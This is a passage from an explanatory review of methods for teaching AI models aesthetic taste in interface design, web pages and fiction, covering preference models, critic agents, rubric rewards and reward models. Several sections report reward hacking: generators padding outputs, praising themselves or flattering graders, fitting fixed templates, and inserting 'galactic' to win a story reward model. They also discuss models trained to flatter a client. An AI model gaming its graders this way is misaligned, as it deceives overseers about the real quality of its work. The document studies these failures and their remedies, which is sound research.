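4. After eight answers, the program can predict choices between new screens. It finds the 100 most similar pairs in the dataset and averages the raters' answers to them, using the newcomer's weights.

Suppose there are three earlier raters, each with a weight of one third. Shown a light and a dark screen, the first two would each choose the dark one with probability 0.2, and the third with probability 0.8. The newcomer chooses the dark one, so the first two raters' weights fall to 1/6 each and the third's rises to 2/3. If, on a similar pair, the first two slightly preferred the light screen (+1 each) and the third strongly preferred the dark one (−2), equal weights would give a prediction of 0,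 or no preference. The new weights give −1, a preference for dark.

The researchers tested the method by treating each of the 20 raters in turn as the newcomer. It predicted the newcomer's choices with about 61% accuracy before they answered any questions and about 62% after eight answers. With equal weights, the method is a pooled model, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the shared data. The pooled model slightly outperformed the personal judges of 2025, although the two tests may not be strictly comparable. GPT-5.2's predictions got worse as it received more of the newcomer's answers.

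Twelve new participants then tried the method on freshly generated screens. Each wrote a short description of the interfaces they liked and answered eight comparisons. GPT-5.2 used the description to generate 16 candidates for each of 20 requests, and the preference model picked one. Participants compared its choices with those of three alternatives:

| How the system produced the screen | Share of comparisons won |
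|---|---|
| Written description, with the preference model choosing | 60.4% |
| Written description, with GPT-5.2 choosing | 50.9% |
| Written description, with neither judge choosing | 47.5% |
| No information about the person | 41.3% |

The participants preferred the interfaces that the method chose, but it is less clear that the eight answers were the reason. The study did not test the same preference model with equal weights, and in the earlier test the answers had added only about one point of accuracy. Much of the advantage over GPT-5.2 could come from the 12,000 earlier judgements. The preference model's selections also beat GPT-5.2's on only 12 of the 20 requests, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

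### How shared and personal taste fit together

These results seem to conflict with the TASTE study. Zhu and colleagues found that designers shared a weak overall order of preference, with no sign of opposing groups, and concluded that one pooled model should work better than a set of specialised ones. The models' different tasks explain part of the conflict. TASTE's models had to predict a panel's majority, for which pooling is the natural method, while DesignPref's had to predict each designer's own choices.

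Designers' preferences can be divided into shared taste, personal taste and noise, as Leder and colleagues did with ratings of paintings. If the strength of preference follows a bell curve, an agreement rate of 62.4% implies that shared taste accounts for about 38% of the variation. Suppose the other 62% is half stable personal taste and half noise. A perfect model of shared taste would then predict a designer's choice 71% of the time, and one that also captured her personal taste perfectly would be right 81% of the time. Designers would have a real common ranking, and personal models would still add ten percentage points of accuracy. If the whole 62% were noise, personal models would add nothing. The equal split is only an assumption, and measuring the real one would take a second, blind round of judging.

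Personal taste can vary continuously, without dividing people into camps. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ratings of faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells by about 20,000 people. His models place the items on shared axes, such as abstract to figurative, and give each person a weight on each axis. For faces, people differed in how much an axis mattered to them but seldom in which end they preferred. For artworks, the weights ranged continuously from preferring figurative work to preferring abstract work, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population as a whole. A pooled model would be wrong about which end those raters prefer, even though they don't form a separate group.

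Higashi found that 10 to 20 judgements were enough to estimate a person's weights and improve predictions for items they had not yet rated. This makes learning from eight comparisons seem more plausible. But the share of people with reversed taste was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks, and none of his data came from graphic or interface design.

### Whether to train on one person's taste

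A personal model suits commissioned work because the client's wishes are part of the job. Pooled votes favour the safe option, which may be what the client wanted to avoid. Her choices can also reveal preferences that her description of her taste leaves out. In the 2026 study, some self-described minimalists chose denser screens when the extra information made browsing easier. When the two conflict, a developer has to decide which to follow, and the client might reasonably insist on her description.

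Peng and colleagues propose updating the model from everyday use, including which suggestions a designer selects, edits or skips. The model could then keep repeating her past choices. If she chose light themes at the start, she would mostly see light themes, and her later choices among them would seem to confirm the preference. The system could occasionally show her a screen that it predicts she will dislike, which would sometimes waste her time but would help it detect changes in her taste.

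Training on one person's approval also encourages flattery. If a client likes small grey text, a model trained on pooled ratings will probably override her preference, but a generator trained to please her will learn to produce it. The retrieval prompt in DesignPref makes this worse because it ranks the user's past choices above general criteria such as readability, which only break ties. The 2026 study's prompt for GPT-5.2 as judge reverses this order. GPT-5.2 first rejects screens that are broken or hard to read, then considers personal taste only among candidates of similar quality. This second order is safer, and a program can enforce part of it by checking contrast for every client.

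The deeper objection is that if "good" means whatever this client would choose, she can never be wrong, and a judge's accuracy measures only how well it imitates her. But people do think their own choices can be wrong, and DesignPref's designers changed 7.3% of theirs when they had to give reasons. A developer could train on these reconsidered choices, which would remove some careless mistakes but would not correct a settled preference for something that doesn't work.

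Interfaces can be judged by how well people can use them as well as by the client's taste, since customers may fail to find a button no matter how much she likes its design. Her taste should count most when she is generating a screen for her own phone, because she is both client and audience. When she commissions a shop's website, a model could predict her approval perfectly and still be a poor guide to what her customers need.

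## Anthropic's web design experiment: written criteria and an AI critic

Another way to give a model one person's taste is to write it down. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, described an experiment that did this. One Claude agent built a web page. A second agent opened the page in a browser, graded it against four written criteria and sent back a critique. The first agent then revised the page.

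The criteria and critiques were text in the agents' prompts, so they changed the pages but not Claude's weights. Other researchers have turned written criteria into a reward for training, which does change a model's weights.

### Four criteria and a strict critic

The author thought a model could not consistently answer whether a design is beautiful, but could grade it against stated principles. Both agents received the same criteria:

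- **Design quality:** colours, type, layout and images combine into a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- **Originality:** the page shows deliberate choices. Unaltered stock components fail, as do familiar signs of AI generation, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** the technical execution is sound, including spacing, colour harmony and contrast.
- **Functionality:** people can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

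Claude already did well on craft and functionality, but its designs were bland, so the author gave the first two criteria more weight. The post doesn't give the weights, but weighting can change which page wins. Suppose a safe page scores 5, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 on the four criteria, and an adventurous one scores 8, 8, 5 and 5. With equal weights, the safe page wins with an average of 6.75 to 6.5. If the first two criteria count three times as much as the others, the adventurous page wins 7.25 to 5.6, even though it is harder to use.

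The author used a separate critic because agents overrate their own work. They confidently praised pages that a person would have called mediocre, especially in design, where no test could show they were wrong. The separate critic was also lenient at first, since it was still a language model judging a language model's work. But making the critic strict was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

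The author calibrated the critic using examples with detailed score breakdowns. These brought its scores closer to the author's preferences and reduced drift between rounds. In a related experiment on building whole applications, the critic would find a real fault, then dismiss it as minor and approve the work. The author had to check its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its prompt several times before the grading was reasonable.

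Each round of the design experiment had three steps:

1. The generator wrote or revised the page.
2. The critic operated the page through Playwright, software that controls a browser, then scored each criterion and wrote a critique.
3. The generator decided whether to refine the design or, if the scores were not improving, start again in a different style.

A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take up to four hours, partly because the critic used the live page instead of looking at one screenshot. This let it notice a button that did nothing, which Apple's judges could not do. But when the author had agents build music software, the critic's feedback was less useful on musical taste because Claude can't hear.

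### The museum website

In the post's main example, the author asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had made a polished, dark landing page, much as the author expected. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and pictures on the walls. Visitors moved between galleries through doorways instead of scrolling. The author had never seen Claude make such a creative leap in a single attempt.

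The author picked this one example because it was striking. A visitor who only wants the opening hours might prefer the ninth version, and the post reports no test with visitors.

Across runs, the critic's scores rose and then levelled off, while the pages tended to become more complex. The author regularly preferred a page from a middle round to the last one. Reward hacking is one possible cause when scores rise but a person prefers earlier work. It can happen without training, because the generator adjusts its work to the critic's feedback.

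The wording of the criteria also affected the designs in ways the author hadn't fully expected. Phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the designs towards a common look. Even before the critic gave any feedback, the first-round pages were noticeably better than those Claude made without such prompting. Some of the improvement therefore came from putting the criteria in the generator's prompt, and the post doesn't measure how much the critic added.

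The post reports no blind comparison by people. The author wrote the criteria, tuned the critic to their own preferences and judged the results. The post is therefore reasonable evidence that the method can move Claude's designs towards one person's taste, but not that other people would prefer them. A critic's high scores can't show that either, because the judge models tested on the TASTE dataset barely beat chance at predicting designers' choices.

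### Turning criteria into a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a training-data company, used written criteria to train a model's weights. They tested the method on medical and science questions, not design. For each question, a strong model used a reference answer to write a list of criteria, seven or eight on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then wrote 16 answers. GPT-4o-mini graded them, and group-relative training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

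In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the judge model marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

The researchers compared this with training on a judge model's overall score from 1 to 10. Their best rubric method raised results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain may be inflated, because that benchmark also grades by rubric and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The GPQA-Diamond gain is less likely to be inflated in this way because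 the test is multiple-choice.

In a further experiment on HealthBench, they varied the source of the criteria.

| What the judge model used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, without a rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

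The reference answers helped the model write better rubrics. A poster has no reference answer, so whoever writes its rubric needs another source of expertise. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. Anthropic's four criteria were a fixed list, though the critic could interpret them differently for each page.

### A page that meets the letter of the criteria

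Suppose a developer uses three criteria to train a generator on museum websites. Page A opens with one painting that fills most of the screen, with the opening hours beneath it in small, well-spaced type. Page B is a stock template with a spinning cube in one corner, unrelated to the museum.

| Criterion | Weight | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors can see the opening hours without scrolling | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
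| The page has a custom visual feature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Headings are larger than the body text | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.65** | **1.00** |

Page A scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.65, while page B gets the full score. The cube satisfies the second criterion as written, though the developer meant that criterion to test originality. Training on this reward would make such cubes more common.

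The developer could require the custom feature to suit the museum. The cube would then fail and both pages would score 0.65, so the rubric would still not rank page A higher. The judge model would also have to decide what suits a museum, which is again a matter of taste.

Gunjal and colleagues tried another approach, in which the judge model is given all the criteria and produces one overall mark. This did best in their main tests, and they warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle. A judge model that considers the whole page might mark it down for the cube. With a single mark, however, a developer can no longer see how much each criterion contributed.

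### Learning the criteria from votes

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, derived criteria for images from people's choices instead of asking an expert to write them. Their method, published in May 2026, starts with 256 preference pairs:

1. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people might have preferred the winning image in each pair and turns the explanations into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller vision-language model, checks each image against every rule. The image's score on a rule is the probability that the model answers "yes".
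3. A program finds the rule weights that best predict the votes. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with each image's total score equal to the weighted sum of its rule scores. A penalty on large weights reduces many of them to zero, and the program keeps at most 20 rules.
4. Gemini examines pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules. The process runs for ten rounds.

In a test of expert preferences between images, rules learned from the data behind HPSv3 matched 62.5% of the experts' choices, while HPSv3 itself matched 59.4%. On HPSv3's own test data, HPSv3 did much better, matching 74.0% of choices compared with 63.9% for the rules. The 256 pairs were not a random sample, because the researchers used an existing reward model to help choose them.

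They then used the rules as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Thirty graduate students chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked this method's image 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The instructions encouraged them to check that the image contained the right objects in the right places, so the result is stronger evidence that the images followed the prompts than that they were beautiful. With only 20 prompts, the margin of error is also probably wider than the reported four points.

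A developer can read the priorities in a learned rubric, unlike those in an ordinary reward model. In one set of rules, the highest weight, 1.52, is on sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above correct text or object counts when the image is much more attractive. A rule against leaving out requested objects to make a scene more attractive has a weight of only 0.02. A developer who disagrees with these priorities can change them.

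Three rules on the list overlap, since they all reward high resolution or fine detail. Their combined weight is 2.28, more than that of the top rule. A deliberately soft photograph could lose points on all three, as Krea's researchers feared with aesthetic scores.

### The case for breaking taste into parts

In *Ending AI Slop* (2026), Thais Castello Branco, the founder of Taste Labs, makes a commercial case for decomposition. Castello Branco argues that it is much easier to check whether something fits a company's brand than whether it is "great", because the company's designers have already chosen its colours, type, motion and textures. A developer can turn many of those choices into checks.

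Her example is the brand of Reducto, a software company. An agent must make a new page for it, and the grader compares the page with the brand's rules, not with the existing website, so the agent can combine the brand's elements in new ways without losing marks. Castello Branco would use a program for whatever it can check reliably and leave context and style to people, since the same slide might suit a start-up but not a finance firm.

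This is a company's account of its own approach. According to the written version of Castello Branco's talk, the Reducto task is an illustration, not a reported training result, and she gives no figures to support her claim that carefully chosen expert data works better than larger amounts of noisy data.

Judging each criterion separately also makes disagreement easier to interpret. Castello Branco treats a dispute about alignment as a possible error, but a dispute about style as useful information about what different people like. A single overall vote mixes the two. The TASTE results fit this distinction fairly well, since designers agreed more about correct text than about colour.

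### The case against

A design can fail even when every part passes, because the parts affect one another. Ornate lettering may look good on a plain background, and a rich pattern may look good behind plain lettering, but the two may clash. A rubric that gives positive weights to both will always score the design that combines them highest. The developer can add a criterion for that combination, but 20 features have 190 possible pairs, and some faults involve three or more features.

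Anthropic's experiment partly avoids this problem because its first criterion, one of the two that counted most, is an overall judgement of whether the design feels like a coherent whole. The experiment therefore supports using written principles to guide a judge model, but it did not test whether taste can be reduced to separate checks.

A list of criteria also tends to favour adding things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using rubrics and a strong grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't.

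The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can be misleading or bloated. The answers were medical texts judged by models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to design. But Anthropic's pages also grew more complex over successive rounds. Arena's second checklist addresses this problem by penalising unwanted additions.

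The problem is worse with a weak grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the trained model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. At first, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. By the end of training, that share had risen to 65%. The grader's most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

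A generator trained on a criterion can also learn an easy way to satisfy it in every output. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which makes the answer look "well-organized" whatever its content. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other ways to get a higher score from a grader, including self-praise, flattery and excessive length.

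*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no fixed template reliably earns a high score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* recommends using programs for as many checks as possible and showing the judge model only the evidence it needs. For instance, a judge that sees a web page but not the generator's description of it can't be swayed by self-praise in that description. Neither remedy helps with a quality that is missing from the rubric.

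### The look of Claude Design

Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool, has made the worry about a common look more concrete. Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic* quotes the New Yorker's Kyle Chayka, who describes cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents, large italic serif type and widely spaced subheadings. In CodePen's *chris corner check it b4 u wreck it* (2026), a web developer made a similar complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He found its designs much nicer than earlier defaults but "very same-y", and saw the look everywhere, including on a small airport café's website.

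The same developer suspects the cause is Anthropic's design "skill", a file of written instructions that Claude reads before it starts work. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* offers some support for this kind of explanation. Its author recorded the browser traffic from one session with Claude Design and found a standard Claude model, a prompt of 30,240 characters, 55 tools and a second agent that checks the work. If that account is right, many people's designs begin with the same instructions. The account is unofficial, though, and doesn't show which features of the look come from the prompt rather than the model's training.

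Anthropic's instructions appear intended to produce the opposite result. In the copy on Skill Store 33's page *Design distinctive, non-templated web UI with intentional typography and palette*, Anthropic tells Claude to work like a studio that gives every client a distinct identity. But a model can follow an instruction to avoid familiar choices by making the same less familiar choice each time. If purple gradients count as a failure, for example, cream backgrounds and serif type may become the default.

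Most of the evidence that the look is spreading comes from people's impressions, which differ. In the week of the launch, Happy Mag's *We spent 24 hours with Claude Design* reported that designers were calling the style "clean, rounded, slightly safe", with no mention of cream or serifs. People looking for a style may also overlook pages made with the same tool that lack it.

Websites were becoming more alike before any of these tools existed. *The Default Is Not a Design Decision* (hipuku, 2026) cites a 2021 study that used computer vision to compare websites from 2003 to 2019. Layouts grew more similar after 2007, and the average distance between sites fell by more than 30%. No comparable study has yet separated Claude Design's effect from that longer trend.

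Users can reduce the sameness by giving the tool their own design materials. Happy Mag found that the results seemed more intentional and less generic when it supplied logos, existing styles and code.

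## Fiction and prose: professional writers, ordinary readers and reward models

Prose from language models has a recognisable style, just as web pages from Claude Design do. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York, has led several studies of what professional writers dislike about this style and whether training can remove it. His team trained a reward model on writers' edits in one study and generators on novelists' books in another. Researchers at Stanford instead trained a reward model on Reddit users' votes. A generator later trained with the Stanford reward model came to use "galactic" in nearly every story.

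### What professional writers changed

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, turned published paragraphs of literary fiction and creative non-fiction into writing instructions. They gave the instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and hired 18 professional writers to edit the results. The writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, working from a list of seven types of fault. The list includes:

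- clichés
- unnecessary exposition, such as stating a feeling that the scene already conveys
- purple prose, or overwrought description and metaphor
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward word choice

In one model-written paragraph, a father and daughter visit a restaurant where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The editor cut that phrase, which would fit almost any Japanese restaurant, and added that the two had been coming for two years, since the mother died. The original didn't include this detail, so the editor had to invent it. Removing faults from model prose can require new material as well as cuts.

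None of the three models wrote better than the others. When writers ranked versions of the same paragraph, they mostly preferred the one another professional had edited, followed by versions a model had edited with writers' edits as examples, and then the unedited originals. Their preference for the professional's edit supports treating each professionally edited paragraph as the preferred half of a preference pair in training, as Apple's researchers did with designers' edits.

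### A reward model trained on edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 such pairs, with the original and edited paragraphs each scored for quality from 1 to 10. One original, about someone waiting in a car in heavy rain, scored 3.3. The editor's cuts included a clause in which the rain seemed to match the narrator's heartbeat, and the edited version scored 7.0.

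The researchers set aside 1,000 pairs for training and made four examples from each. In two, the task was to choose the better paragraph, with the pair shown once in each order so that position could not reveal the answer. In the other two, the task was to predict each paragraph's score. They used these examples to fine-tune ModernBERT-Large, a language model that represents text as numbers but doesn't generate text. It did better than versions they built on Llama 3.1, a far larger model.

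The researchers tested the reward model on 4,729 comparisons drawn from five collections. The table shows how often it and three existing systems chose the better text. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text, and the researchers used it as a judge by counting whichever text it rated more human as its choice.

| Comparison | Reward model trained on edits | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
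| Published fiction against a model's version | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Model-written paragraphs, edited and unedited | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Short stories, mostly by models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| Award-winning author against a student's imitation | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Arena users' votes on creative writing | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| **Average of the five** | **74.3%** | **64.3%** | **40.9%** | **65.0%** |

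The reward model's lead over o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, comes entirely from the first two rows. Pangram's perfect score in the first row shows that a judge can succeed there just by recognising machine prose. The second row uses the same kind of text as the reward model's training data. Over the other three rows, o3 averages 70.8% and the reward model 66.3%. The reward model clearly learned from the edits how to judge edited model prose, but there is little sign that they made it a better judge of writing in general.

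For the first and fourth rows, the researchers assumed the published author's paragraph was better, without having anyone compare the texts. That is a reasonable guess on average, but it means any preference for a student's version counts as a mistake.

Even so, GPT-4o chose the paragraph of published New Yorker fiction over a model's version only 7.5% of the time. If a developer had used it as the judge model in training, it would have rewarded the style that the professional writers edited out.

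### Choosing among twenty revisions

The researchers then tested whether the reward model could pick out prose that human readers would find better. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on the writers' edits to find weak phrases in a draft, propose replacements and insert them. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, a fine-tuned model produced 20 revisions. The reward model scored them, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft.

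Three professional writers ranked three versions of each text. They came from a group of nine recruited through Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revision with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Revision chosen at random from those that remained | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing well among the revisions, since a randomly chosen one ranked only slightly above the draft. Writers were also more likely to agree with the scores when the difference between them was larger. A writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

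In this test, the generator has little chance to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, because it makes only 20 attempts and doesn't learn from their scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, which would reward outputs that exploit those weaknesses thousands of times.

### LitBench and the meaning of an upvote

Edits by professionals are expensive, but readers on Reddit have been voting on stories for years. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others write stories from it. They paired stories that shared a premise and treated the one with more upvotes as the preferred story.

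Raw vote counts would have been misleading, so they filtered the pairs:

1. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the two counts had to differ by at least 25%.
2. The winner had to be the later of the two, so it could not have won by having more time to collect votes.
3. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs. The researchers removed pairs until shorter and longer winners were in balance.

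This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480, all from 2023 or later, for testing. Filtering the pairs mattered more than having more of them. A small reward model trained on about nine times as many pairs, without the rule about posting order, reached only 65% accuracy. Another, trained without the length correction, reached 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

On the test pairs, the best reward models matched the votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the judge models, scored 73%, and small open models mostly scored between 56% and 60%. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) still argues for reward models that explain why one story is better, on the grounds that reasons give reinforcement learning more detailed guidance than a score alone.

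Upvotes reflect several things besides quality. Someone who votes for a story may never have read the one it is paired with. Fein and colleagues cite research suggesting that people vote partly for social reasons, and they note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. In the 50 pairs they read themselves, the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever joke, while the losers tended to be dry or confusing. Bad grammar was seldom the reason a story lost. A good, quiet story without a twist may therefore be at a disadvantage on this forum.

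The reward model was also much weaker on stories written by machines. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowdworkers preferred its "best" story 57% of the time and its "worst" 41%. Those pairs should have been easy to judge, because the reward model had rated them the furthest apart in quality. This is a concern for anyone who plans to train a generator on its scores, because every story it scores during training would be machine-written.

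### Reinforcement learning with a story reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been post-trained, on 12,414 LitBench premises. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 premises, and LitBench's reward model scored them. The researchers used a variant of group-relative training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't exaggerate small differences in score.

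The reward kept rising throughout. On EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate test of quality in which a judge model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria, the generator's score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the premise. The share of the generator's written reasoning that named the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts also rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. The generator had apparently learned to associate high rewards with that forum.

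To counter this, the researchers added penalties during training:

1. Every five steps, a second model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories. It is told which ones scored above their group's average.
2. It looks for faults that the high-scoring stories share, and may add one to a list of penalties.
3. A judge model checks every new story against the list.
4. Each fault it finds reduces the story's reward by 0.5. A story that scores 12 and has three listed faults receives 10.5.
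5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the stories in a batch triggers it.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a text that scores 0.5 higher than another has a 62% chance of winning a vote between them. If a fault raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5, the text still scores higher with the fault than without it, despite the penalty. This may be why some faults became rarer in the researchers' experiments but didn't disappear.

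GLM 5.2 proposed 15 distinct penalties for stories, including ones for excessive length, sentimental epilogues, pseudo-profound dialogue, threats that grow to a cosmic scale, a line from the premise repeated as a refrain, and a climactic twist that reveals someone's hidden heroism. The twist looks like an exaggeration of something Reddit's voters do like, since LitBench's winning stories often had one. The length penalty was among the first, at step 25. The generator had padded its stories even though Fein and colleagues had balanced their training pairs for length.

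With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The reward model ranked the two runs in the opposite order, giving stories from late in training an average of 12.19 without the penalties and 10.93 with them. Taken at face value, that gap means Reddit's voters would prefer the unpenalised stories about 78% of the time.

No human readers evaluated the stories, so the results can't show whether the generator had exploited the reward model or had found what the voters enjoy. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, so it may simply have given higher scores to stories without the faults it had listed. The researchers checked for this in their other task, mental health counselling, where scores from two further judge models confirmed the improvement, but they reported no such check for fiction.

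They also tested a more permanent repair on the counselling task, retraining the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that illustrated the faults they had found. The generator then exploited it again, mostly in different ways. If the same happens with fiction, a reward model trained on writers' edits would catch the clichés those writers had marked, but the generator might well find new ones.

### Training on an author's complete works

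A developer can also train on good writing itself, without votes or scores. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a given author, using a description of the content and 20 samples of the author's work. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

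In the first part of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the prompt alone. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained that author's copy to produce each passage from its description. They excluded the passages on which they based the test from the training data.

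The 28 MFA writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared the excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. The MFA writers never judged their own work. Both groups chose which excerpt was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer to the author's style.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's. With only two options, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. When judging style, trained readers chose the fine-tuned model about 74 times in 100, or 2.85 times as often as the human. Squaring 2.85 gives about 8.1, close to the reported ratio of 8.16, which is easy to misread as meaning that they chose the model eight times as often.

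| Model and readers | Style: odds ratio | Style: model chosen | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, MFA readers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, MFA readers | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

The percentages for the prompted models are conversions from the odds ratios, and those for the fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates.

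Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' verdict on both style and quality. The result for style is strong, but the one for quality is less secure because its confidence interval runs from 52% to 63% and it comes from only 270 judgements by those readers. All the fine-tuning results also depend on just 30 model-written excerpts, one per author, each of which the researchers compared with three human-written ones.

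The human writers were imitating someone else for $75 an excerpt, so the study doesn't show that the models can beat these writers' own fiction. It also doesn't cover anything longer than a page or two. But the writers had no time limit and were given the same task as the models.

### Votes or good examples

GPT-4o had already been post-trained on human preferences when it lost to the MFA writers. It began to win after further training that used no votes, rubric or reward model. Pangram classified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. This suggests that the model is capable of other styles and that later training can replace much of the familiar chatbot style. Similarly, fine-tuning Meta's Emu image generator on 2,000 well-chosen pictures greatly improved its output.

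The two kinds of training also have different aims. A model that learns from examples does best when its outputs vary in the same way as the author's writing, including its odd sentences, while preference training tends to reduce variety.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting but had no version trained on readers' preferences for the same authors, so their result doesn't show that training on examples is better than training on preferences. Their task also suited imitation unusually well, since each author's books defined the target. A developer who wants a model to write well in general has to decide whose books to use, which is again a question of taste. Examples also contain no information about the model's own faults, which an editor's changes supply.

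This kind of fine-tuning also faces a legal obstacle. The researchers used books by living authors and argue that US copyright law should not treat such training as fair use if the model then imitates those authors. Generating 100,000 words this way cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for the same length from the MFA writers, although the model's text would still need a lot of editing to become a book.

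### Why trained and general readers disagree

General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, while trained readers rejected it nearly three times out of four. Earlier, in 2024, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that non-expert readers also rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by famous poets, and suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* cites studies in which people were close to chance at telling AI-written poetry and prose from human work, even when they felt certain.

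One explanation is that general readers miss faults that trained readers notice. In the study of authors' styles, the more confidently Pangram identified a prompted excerpt as AI-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers showed no such aversion. Trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with a Fleiss' kappa (another statistic that corrects for chance) of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.08 to 0.26 for general readers.

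Experience matters particularly for recognising clichés, because a phrase becomes one through repetition. Someone who has read 50 stories by the same model will be tired of the word "galactic", while a reader who sees it in a single story has no reason to object. Most preference data comes from people who compare only two texts, so their votes can't reflect this kind of fault.

The other explanation is that the trained readers apply a standard particular to their profession. They came from a small number of American programmes, and Fein and colleagues cite research that found such programmes assign very similar reading. People who have studied the same books will tend to agree, whether or not their standard is a good one for everybody else. The writers' list of faults also reflects a taste for restraint and specific detail. Many successful nineteenth-century novels explain their characters'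 feelings at length, and an editor working from that list might cut many of those passages.

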